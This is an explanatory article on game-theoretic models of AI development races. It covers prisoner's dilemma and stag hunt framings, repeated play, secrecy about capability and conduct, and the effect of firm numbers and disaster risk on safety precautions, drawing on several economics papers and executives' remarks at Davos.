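# Game-Theoretic Models of AI Development Races: Secrecy, Repeated Play and the Evidence

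## The question and the game theory behind it

In an AI development race, companies or governments each try to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, and hurrying raises the risk of a disaster. Economists use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when such rivals would hurry and when they would hold back. In some models every competitor develops at full speed, although all of them would do better going slower together, while in others the same competitors hold each other back without any authority over them. Much of the difference comes from what the modeller assumes about whether rivals can respond to each other and what they can see.

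The question came up twice in January 2026 at Davos, the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to do the same. "I think so," Hassabis answered. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed at least on minimum standards, according to a passage from Robert Wright's newsletter reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

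On another panel, Hassabis appeared with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei expected AI to be better than people at everything in perhaps one or two years, while Hassabis expected this to take five to ten. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei that he could just slow down, he said he could not. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, his reason was that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

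One line from that panel, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world", has been misattributed to Amodei. The AI policy newsletter Transformer credits him with it in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, as do the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Racing to Ruin*. The speaker is Hassabis in both the World Economic Forum's transcript and the one that accompanies Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). The error matters little, since Amodei had already said he wished for five to ten years.

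Amodei described two races and expected different outcomes from them. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. The technology and its dangers are the same in both races, and the temptation to get ahead is roughly the same. He gave no reason on stage for expecting agreement in one race but not the other.

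By September, Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown, and within nine hours on one Saturday the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace of development, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit can slow AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

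### What a race model contains

A race model needs players, choices, payoffs and information, and a modeller can change any one of these without changing the others. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is a good example because it states all four explicitly.

The players are two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Racing means developing at full speed. Pacing means increasing capability only as fast as the safety threshold advances, which is slower than racing but faster than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also distinguishes pacing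 from a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, and asks for development slow enough to be safe.

Players have fewer choices in some other models. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm chooses only when to stop. Until then it advances at full speed, and afterwards it cannot restart. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, each developer decides just once how much safety to give up for speed.

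Fudenberg and Koh give firm *i* a profit at each moment of exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability, Aⱼ is its rival's, and α > β > 0. A firm's profit therefore rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, a firm that gains one unit of capability alone raises its own profit by 35 per cent and cuts its rival's by 18 per cent. If both gain a unit, both profits rise by about 10.5 per cent, so the firms have a reason to advance even without rivalry. The risk of a disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, gives them a reason to hold back. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. It is zero while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, it is positive and does not fall as the gap between that firm's capability and the threshold widens.

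The firms' payoffs count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. The two papers also differ in where the danger comes from. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it comes from having capability in excess of safety, so a firm that pauses above the threshold stays exposed until safety catches up. In *Racing to Ruin*, it comes from the act of developing, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

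Information is what each player knows when it chooses. In the basic version, both firms always see both capabilities and the safety threshold. In a variant, a firm cannot see its rival's internal capability until the rival deploys it.

Solving such a model means looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. A strategy is a full plan, with a choice for every situation that might arise. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players. For games that unfold over time, economists usually look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan must also remain its best one after any course of events. This extra condition rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

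### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the simplest race model, two labs each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pace or to race. The first number in each cell below is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Lab A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it does better whatever the other player does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paced. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation (here, pacing) to mutual defection.

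In this game, a promise to pace doesn't remove either lab's incentive to race. A lab would gain 2 by racing if it believed its rival's promise, and 1 if it didn't. An enforceable agreement would change the payoffs. If an authority could fine a lab more than 2 for racing, the lab would get less than 3 by racing alone and less than 0 if both raced, so pacing would become the dominant strategy. At Davos, Amodei complained about how hard it is to get an enforceable agreement with an adversary.

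Now change a single payoff. Suppose that a lab racing alone runs such a risk of disaster that its 5 shrinks to 2.

| Stag hunt | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Lab A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is no longer dominant. If B paces, A does better to pace as well (3 against 2), and if B races, A does better to race (1 against 0). Economists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or go off separately after a hare. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and which one the labs reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A believes B will pace with probability *p*, pacing brings A 3*p* on average and racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should pace when *p* is above one half. Two labs that both prefer mutual pacing can still end up racing because each doubts that the other will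 pace.

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can find themselves in either sort of situation. When the risk is low relative to the profits from further development, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high relative to those profits, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. (Low risk does not by itself make a dilemma. If the danger is slight enough, two firms that both press on may simply be doing what suits them both.)

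Transformer called the executives' position at Davos a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. The same is true of a lab in the stag hunt that expects its rival to race. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were certain that its rival was pacing, and Hassabis's "I think so" does not settle that. He may have meant that Google DeepMind would keep to a pause if everyone else did, which would make the game a stag hunt, or only that a pause by everyone is better than a race by everyone, which is true in both games. Wright thought this was easy for Hassabis to say, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon. There is a separate dispute about which game fits AI, mostly over the payoffs.

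### Playing the dilemma again and again

Both tables describe one-shot games, in which each player chooses once and cannot respond to what the other did. AI companies, however, face the same few rivals month after month. In a repeated game, which runs over many rounds or continuously, later choices can depend on earlier ones, so a lab can make its restraint conditional on its rival's.

Suppose the labs repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with no fixed end. Each lab has a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3δ today, and the same payoff a round later is worth 3δ². Suppose also that both labs play grim trigger, a strategy in which a lab cooperates until it sees one defection and then defects forever.

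If neither ever defects, each lab gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If one lab races now, it gets 5 in this round. Its rival sees this and races forever after, the defector's best reply is to keep racing too, and so it gets 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Pacing is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and hence

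δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cheating gains a lab 2 once and loses it 2 in every later round, so a lab keeps to pacing if it gives the next round at least half the weight of this one. The punishment is also credible, because once each lab expects the other to race, racing is its own best choice. A larger payoff for racing alone makes pacing harder to sustain. If that payoff were 9 instead of 5, the discount factor would have to be at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75.

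Even a patient lab can have a δ below the threshold, because the discount factor also has to cover the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose a lab gives next round's payoff a weight of 0.95 but sees only an even chance that the race will still be open by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.475, and grim trigger fails. A decisive lead has a similar effect, because a lab that expects to win outright with its next move expects no later rounds in which it could be punished. A long detection lag, the time between a rival's change of conduct and the other side learning of it, also weakens cooperation by lengthening the round in which cheating pays. And if both labs know in advance which round is the last, cooperation unravels from the end. They will race in the last round whatever has happened, so nothing in it can reward restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies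 to every earlier round.

Grim trigger is one of many possible strategies, and the folk theorem describes the outcomes that such strategies can sustain. If the players are patient enough and can see each other's past moves, any division of payoffs that the game allows can be an equilibrium outcome, so long as each player gets more on average than it could secure for itself against a hostile rival. In the dilemma above, a lab can always secure 1 by racing. Mutual pacing gives each lab 3, which meets this condition. So does a lopsided deal in which both labs pace except that Lab A races in every fourth round, which averages 3.5 for A and 2.25 for B. The theorem is called "folk" because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it.

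Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game at any discount factor, so the folk theorem does not predict, as people sometimes assume, that rivals who keep meeting will cooperate. If each lab expects the other to race in every round no matter what, pacing in any round lowers its payoff by 1 and changes nothing later.

Repetition turns the dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Suppose δ is 0.75 and each lab chooses between grim trigger and racing in every round. Two labs on grim trigger get 3 a round, and two labs that always race get 1. Against a rival on grim trigger, a lab that always races gets 5 once and 1 thereafter, a discounted average of 2, while the rival averages 0.75. Each lab should again match the other, so the outcome still depends on expectations, but the threshold is lower than before. Grim trigger is the better plan if a lab thinks there is at least a 20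 per cent chance that its rival is using it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a similar probability, which they call trust. It is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being the kind that would stop if it saw the other stop, as opposed to a "crazy type" that never stops.

### Whether rivals can respond, and what they can see

Race models differ in whether the players can respond to each other and in what each player can see. These differences are independent, so a one-shot race can be open and a repeated race can be secret. The labs in the first table play a one-shot race in which they know every payoff, and they still race. In a secret repeated race, a lab playing grim trigger cannot punish a rival's move, because it does not see it. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the question of observing a rival's moves does not arise in the 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, since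 each developer moves only once and could not act on what it saw.

Secrecy in an AI race takes two forms. Hidden capability is secrecy about how advanced a rival's AI is, and hidden conduct is secrecy about what a rival is doing, such as whether it has really slowed down. An inspector who finds a rival's data centres idle has seen its conduct but may still not know how good the model on its servers is. A lab that reads a rival's latest test scores learns about its capability but cannot tell from them whether the rival broke a promise last week.

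Capability is the accumulated result of conduct, so observing one gives information about the other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, anyone who sees a firm's capability on two dates can work out its average speed in between. A firm that gained 3 units in a period when full speed would have brought 10 was running at 0.3. Hiding capability can therefore hide conduct too. When Fudenberg and Koh keep a firm's internal capability out of sight until deployment, they find that a longer lag before deployment makes breaking away from pacing more attractive, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Cooperation suffers because the rival cannot see the firm speeding up, so the problem is hidden conduct, although they present the result as one about hidden capabilities.

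Hidden capability with no such effect on conduct still leaves a lab unsure how close its rival is to winning and how much a burst of speed would be worth. That uncertainty can matter even when everyone moves only once, whereas hidden conduct matters only if someone could have responded to it.

| What rivals cannot see | One-shot game | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each lab knows who is ahead, but has no later round in which to reward or punish | Threats can sustain pacing if the discount factor is high enough; mutual racing is still an equilibrium |
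| Capability only | Each lab chooses its speed on a guess about how far along its rival is | A lab can answer a rival's speeding up, but must guess how close the rival is to winning |
| Conduct only | No different from an open one-shot game, since nobody could respond anyway | Threats weaken, because a lab cannot answer a defection it has not seen |
| Both | Same as hidden capability alone | A lab must guess whether its rival has slowed and also how near it is to winning |

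Even when conduct is hidden, a lab can learn something about its rival's conduct from its own results. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, a lab that paces and receives 0 instead of 3 knows at once what its rival did. AI companies have no such clear signal. A drop in revenue or a rival's impressive release may have many causes, and may come long after the decision that led to it.

Amodei writes as if his two races fall in different parts of this table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that set off the September endorsements, he lists coordination with authoritarian governments last among three steps and warns that compliance is hard to verify. His first step is for every leading company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. He calls this the key to verifying any commitment to pace,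 and Anthropic undertook to do it without waiting for the others. This access is a remedy for hidden conduct. Evaluators inside a company could tell its rivals that it had kept its word without revealing how good its unreleased models are.

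## One-shot races: what happens when rivals know each other's capability

If evaluators inside a company told its rivals how good its unreleased models were, they could make a race more dangerous, even though a lab that knew it was well ahead would have less to fear. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that such information can have this effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. In their model, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

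### A race that the highest score wins

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.2 and complete precautions scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, which scores 0.4.

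After that, only the winner's safety matters. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so in this example there is an even chance of disaster. The maximum µ measures how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. If µ is 3, many teams are too far behind for that to help, but if µ is 0.1, the team that takes the most risk wins.

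A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave aside teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer the disaster.)

Suppose that no team knows any capability. All *n* teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that shaves a small amount ε off its safety raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *es* to it, because a rival's AI would have brought it (1 − *e*)*s* on average and its own brings *s*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and then it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain, ε*es*/µ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, when

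*s* = µ/(*en*).

This is the equilibrium, capped at 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

Suppose each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's. In equilibrium it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so the weakest teams take the fewest safety precautions. A weak team seldom wins, so the danger its win would create has little effect on its choice, while a strong team expects to win and has more reason to be careful. The most capable team still always wins, so a disaster is likely only when even the best team is weak.

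When every team knows every capability, the result depends on Δ, the gap between the best team and the runner-up. The best team wins and takes precautions of Δ/*e*. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and a lead Δ = 0.2, for instance, its safety is 0.4. A runner-up that accepts defeat can expect a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To win, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which would lower its expected payoff below 0.2, so it stays behind. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. Even a very capable team therefore takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

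Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, low µ | Chance of disaster, higher µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), if µ < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
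| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

Armstrong and colleagues plot these formulas for two teams and for five, at enmities of 1 and 0.5. Some values from them:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
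| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

In every row, most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, self-knowledge raises the risk from zero to 33.3 per cent, and learning about the rival adds another 8.4 percentage points. With five teams, learning about the rivals adds only half a point. Secrecy between rivals cannot stop a lab from knowing what it has built. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams knew almost nothing even about their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is harder to believe of companies that now train and test a new model every few months.

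The last two columns therefore show that whether hidden capability makes the race safer depends on enmity and µ. At full enmity, making every capability public never lowers the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, it lowers the risk when µ is small and raises it when µ is large. With two teams, the two formulas give the same risk at µ = 1⅔.

As µ grows, the risk falls faster when teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then reckless only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/µⁿ for n teams. When all capabilities are public, a reckless winner requires only that the top two teams be close, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/µ. At low enmity, a runner-up that knows the leader's capability has little reason to challenge it, while a weak team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities keeps cutting corners even when it barely minds losing. With two teams and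 µ = 1, as enmity approaches zero, the risk falls to zero if capabilities are public, but only to a third if each team knows just its own.

Adding teams raises the danger when capabilities are all public or all unknown. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the danger once capability matters enough, because a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still favour mergers, since splitting teams up would help only in special cases and only if the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities. They also suggest that teams keep what they know secret when enmity or the importance of capability is high, but warn that this can make it harder to build trust.

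### When the better performer can lose

A team in this model wins for certain if its score is higher by a millionth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the capabilities, the safety choice and enmity, and replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. Their players are two states. Each state's performance is its capability minus its safety, *k* = *x* − *s*, and state *i* beats state *j* with probability

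exp(*mk*ᵢ) / (exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)).

The number *m*, called decisiveness, measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6 and 88 per cent when *m* is 20. In the limit of infinite *m*, the better performer always wins and the model becomes the two-team version of Armstrong's.

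Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three information cases. They prove that a race is never more dangerous when teams know no capabilities than when each team knows only its own, which agrees with Armstrong's result. They also prove that in both cases a more decisive race is riskier, unless the risk is already zero. There is no general formula for public capabilities, so they rely on simulations. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below 6, and private information is safer above that.

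Making capabilities public can raise or lower the danger, depending on how far apart the rivals are. If they learn that the gap is wide, the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners and the leader has little to fear. Rivals who learn that they are close both cut safety to get ahead. In a fully decisive race with the same µ and enmity, about one in seven pairs of states are more than 0.9 apart in capability, and the leader in those pairs takes every precaution. About as many pairs are less than 0.1 apart, and their chance of disaster is nearly 89 per cent or higher.

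Luck changes the balance because it does most for the pairs that are close. Take two equally capable states that know they are equal. If one of them shaves ε off its safety, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. As before, winning in the rival's place is worth *es*, and the cost is the extra danger in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *m*ε*es*/4 = ε/2, so

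*s* = 2/(*me*),

up to the maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster between equals is 89 per cent when *m* is 20, 63 per cent when *m* is 6 and 26 per cent when *m* is 3. Below about 2.2 both states take every precaution. Decisiveness and enmity enter this formula as a product, so halving either one does as much good as halving the other.

States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because each expects a fairly wide gap between winner and loser, so a little luck hardly changes what it gains by cutting corners. A weak state does not learn that it is outclassed, so it keeps taking risks. Luck also sometimes lets such a state win, which puts the most reckless competitor in charge of the technology.

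The two papers therefore differ on public information because of one assumption, the rule for who wins. Their disagreement is also narrower than it seems. At the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, Armstrong's formulas for a fully decisive race give a risk of about 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are public or private. The extra danger from openness must then appear somewhere above *m* = 6 and fade as the race becomes perfectly decisive. At higher values of µ, the extra danger would persist even in a perfectly decisive race. With full enmity and µ = 2, as in the first row of the table above, it is 8 percentage points.

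Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, by making overall safety a weighted average of the two states' precautions. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, the enmity is 0.9 and the weights are equal, precautions fall to 55 per cent of their former level, unless that level was capped at the limit of 1. In their simulations, this extra danger appears under all three kinds of information. This matters for AI because a losing lab may well have a dangerous model of its own.

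Emery-Xu and colleagues draw their evidence from history. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers read this as a race that hidden capability made worse. They contrast it with the space race, in which the public launch of Sputnik showed two close rivals where they stood and set off a rush. The cases illustrate the mechanism but are weak tests of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to fit, and the missile build-up was largely a contest over numbers of an existing weapon, which they otherwise distinguish from a race to invent a new one.

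Their account of the atomic bomb is more relevant to how decisiveness changes. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year's effort would achieve, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and secrecy and spending both rose. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capability helps early in a race and is dangerous near its end. When they wrote, they thought human-level AI was decades away. If AI companies now share Amodei's expectation of one or two years and are confident of the route, the same reasoning would imply that the race has become more decisive, although nobody has measured *m* for AI.

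### More firms, and a prize worth less than nothing

In these models, the only drawback of safety is that a team loses ground in the race. In practice, safety also takes researchers and computing power that could have gone into speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, focuses on how firms divide these limited resources as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of "doom" (the paper's term) but delays arrival.

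They find that fragmentation, where more firms share the same total resources, leads each firm to put a larger fraction of its resources into speed. This raises both the industry's total speed and the chance that AGI, once it arrives, brings doom.

There is also a critical number of firms below which a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain from it. With more firms than that, each expects to lose by reaching AGI but races anyway. Dziuda's explanation (UChicago Harris, 2026) is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

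Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 10 to a firm if doom is avoided, that doom costs every firm 20, and that the chance of doom is 40 per cent whoever wins. Reaching AGI first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 to a firm, while losing to a rival is worth 0.4 × −20 = −8. Every firm would be best off if nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but a firm that expects someone to build it is 6 better off by being first. If the risk of doom were 20 per cent, winning would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Extra firms can turn this expected gain into a loss by moving resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk of doom.

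*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a related model with a "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money by doing so. The paper uses this result to argue against the idea, familiar from nuclear deterrence, that players will hold back if the shared catastrophe is large enough. A firm that holds back alone would still suffer the catastrophe.

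Bueno de Mesquita suggests that the model explains why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since rules for the whole industry would relieve the pressure on each firm. What Amodei and Hassabis said at Davos fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because an executive who believed his own company was more careful than its rivals might say and do the same things.

The critical number also matters for policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm puts some of the extra resources into safety. Above the critical number, more resources increase doom risk. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

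In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that a race is most dangerous with two competitors. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology, and the loosest restrictions alone determine the chance of catastrophe. Loosening its restrictions raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This fraction falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten, because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. The result holds when players value winning much less than they fear the catastrophe. A single developer would still be safer than two, but merging five labs into two could increase the danger in Polborn's model, whereas it would reduce the danger in Armstrong's whenever all capabilities are public.

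If a technological advantage is decisive enough, every player in Polborn's model drops all the restrictions it can, even when the prize is trivial compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that if one firm can credibly commit on its own to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a lab that made such a commitment would only have given its rival a payoff of 5. Commitment works in this model because firms choose how fast to go as well as whether to race, and each firm's best speed depends on the speed of the others.

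How much it would achieve is less certain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies labs that each make a single, permanent choice of what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. His main example borrows its assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule that did best for the three labs together, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit of the common rule is lost. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided, and that they may not slow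 down at all.

Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with Armstrong's result because publishing findings does more than reveal who is ahead. It also gives every lab the same capability, so none can get ahead, and each lab's research makes every lab's models more dangerous, including its own. Telling a rival that it is slightly behind, without giving it the means to catch up, produces the close and visible contest that Armstrong and colleagues worried about. Real publication would fall well short of Gan's ideal because it comes late and labs withhold some of their work.

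### What a single move leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium step by step, each cutting its safety a little, then a little more as the others do the same. That describes a race with many moves, but their model has only one. If teams could watch each other's precautions and adjust, a team could also answer a rival's extra caution with its own, which a one-shot game doesn't allow. Even a small change in timing can matter. In Polborn's model, total recklessness is always an equilibrium when everyone chooses at once, sometimes alongside safer ones, but he notes that only the safest equilibrium would remain if the players moved in turn.

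The advice to keep capability secret also assumes that each team moves only once. Public information does harm in these models because a team that sees a close rival can respond only by cutting its own safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information might have a different effect if agreements were possible, since states could then make their behaviour depend on each other's. Their model also takes who knows what as given, although real states decide what to disclose and spy on one another. It holds decisiveness fixed throughout the race, even though their own history of the bomb describes it as rising.

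None of these models supports secrecy about conduct, because hiding conduct makes no difference when rivals cannot respond to it. In some models where rivals move again, learning sooner what a rival is doing makes restraint easier to sustain. The firm in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also has to find a way to commit itself before the race begins. In a repeated game, the prospect of a rival's response can make that commitment unnecessary.

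## Which game the payoffs describe

The payoffs determine how much rivals need to respond to each other. A government that would stop developing dangerous AI even while its rival raced needs no threats or promises to hold it back. If a government would race even when it was certain its rival had stopped, nothing can hold it back in a one-shot game. Much of the argument over whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma is about where governments fall between these extremes, which depends on how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be and what a state loses by coming second.

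### Two thresholds

Suppose two states each choose once whether to race or stop. The numbers here are invented. If neither races, nobody builds the technology and both get 0. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If there is a disaster, both get −40. Each state that races has a chance *p* of causing a disaster, independently of the other, so the risk is *p* with one racer and 2*p* − *p*² with two.

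| | State B stops | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A stops | 0, 0 | −10 − 30*p*, 10 − 50*p* |
| State A races | 10 − 50*p*, −10 − 30*p* | −80*p* + 40*p*², −80*p* + 40*p*² |

If B stops, A does better to stop too when 10 − 50*p* is below 0, or *p* is above 20 per cent. This is the matching threshold, above which a state would match a rival that stopped. If B races, A does better to stop when −10 − 30*p* is greater than −80*p* + 40*p*². That simplifies to (4*p* − 1)(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* must be above 25 per cent. This is the solo threshold, above which a state would stop alone.

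| Chance of disaster per racer | Racing alone | Stopping alone | Both racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | −13 | −7.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 22% | −1 | −16.6 | −15.7 | Stag hunt |
| 30% | −5 | −19 | −20.4 | Stopping is best whatever the rival does |

A worse disaster lowers both thresholds. If it cost 80 instead of 40, they would be 11.1 and 12.5 per cent.

### Arguments that the race is a stag hunt

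In these terms, most writers who deny that AI is a prisoner's dilemma are claiming that the real risk is above the matching threshold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher published in August 2026, uses nearly the same payoffs. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a disaster, its matching threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*). That is 10 per cent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay argues against Hunter Ash, a commentator who rejects most AI safety arguments and who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. By the essay's formula, the threshold is 50 per cent only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good.

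In the essay's model, no risk of disaster short of certainty gives a state reason to stop while its rival races. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a state that stops alone gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In the discussion under the essay, the author adds that if the loser's AI is dangerous too, stopping can become the best choice whatever the rival does.

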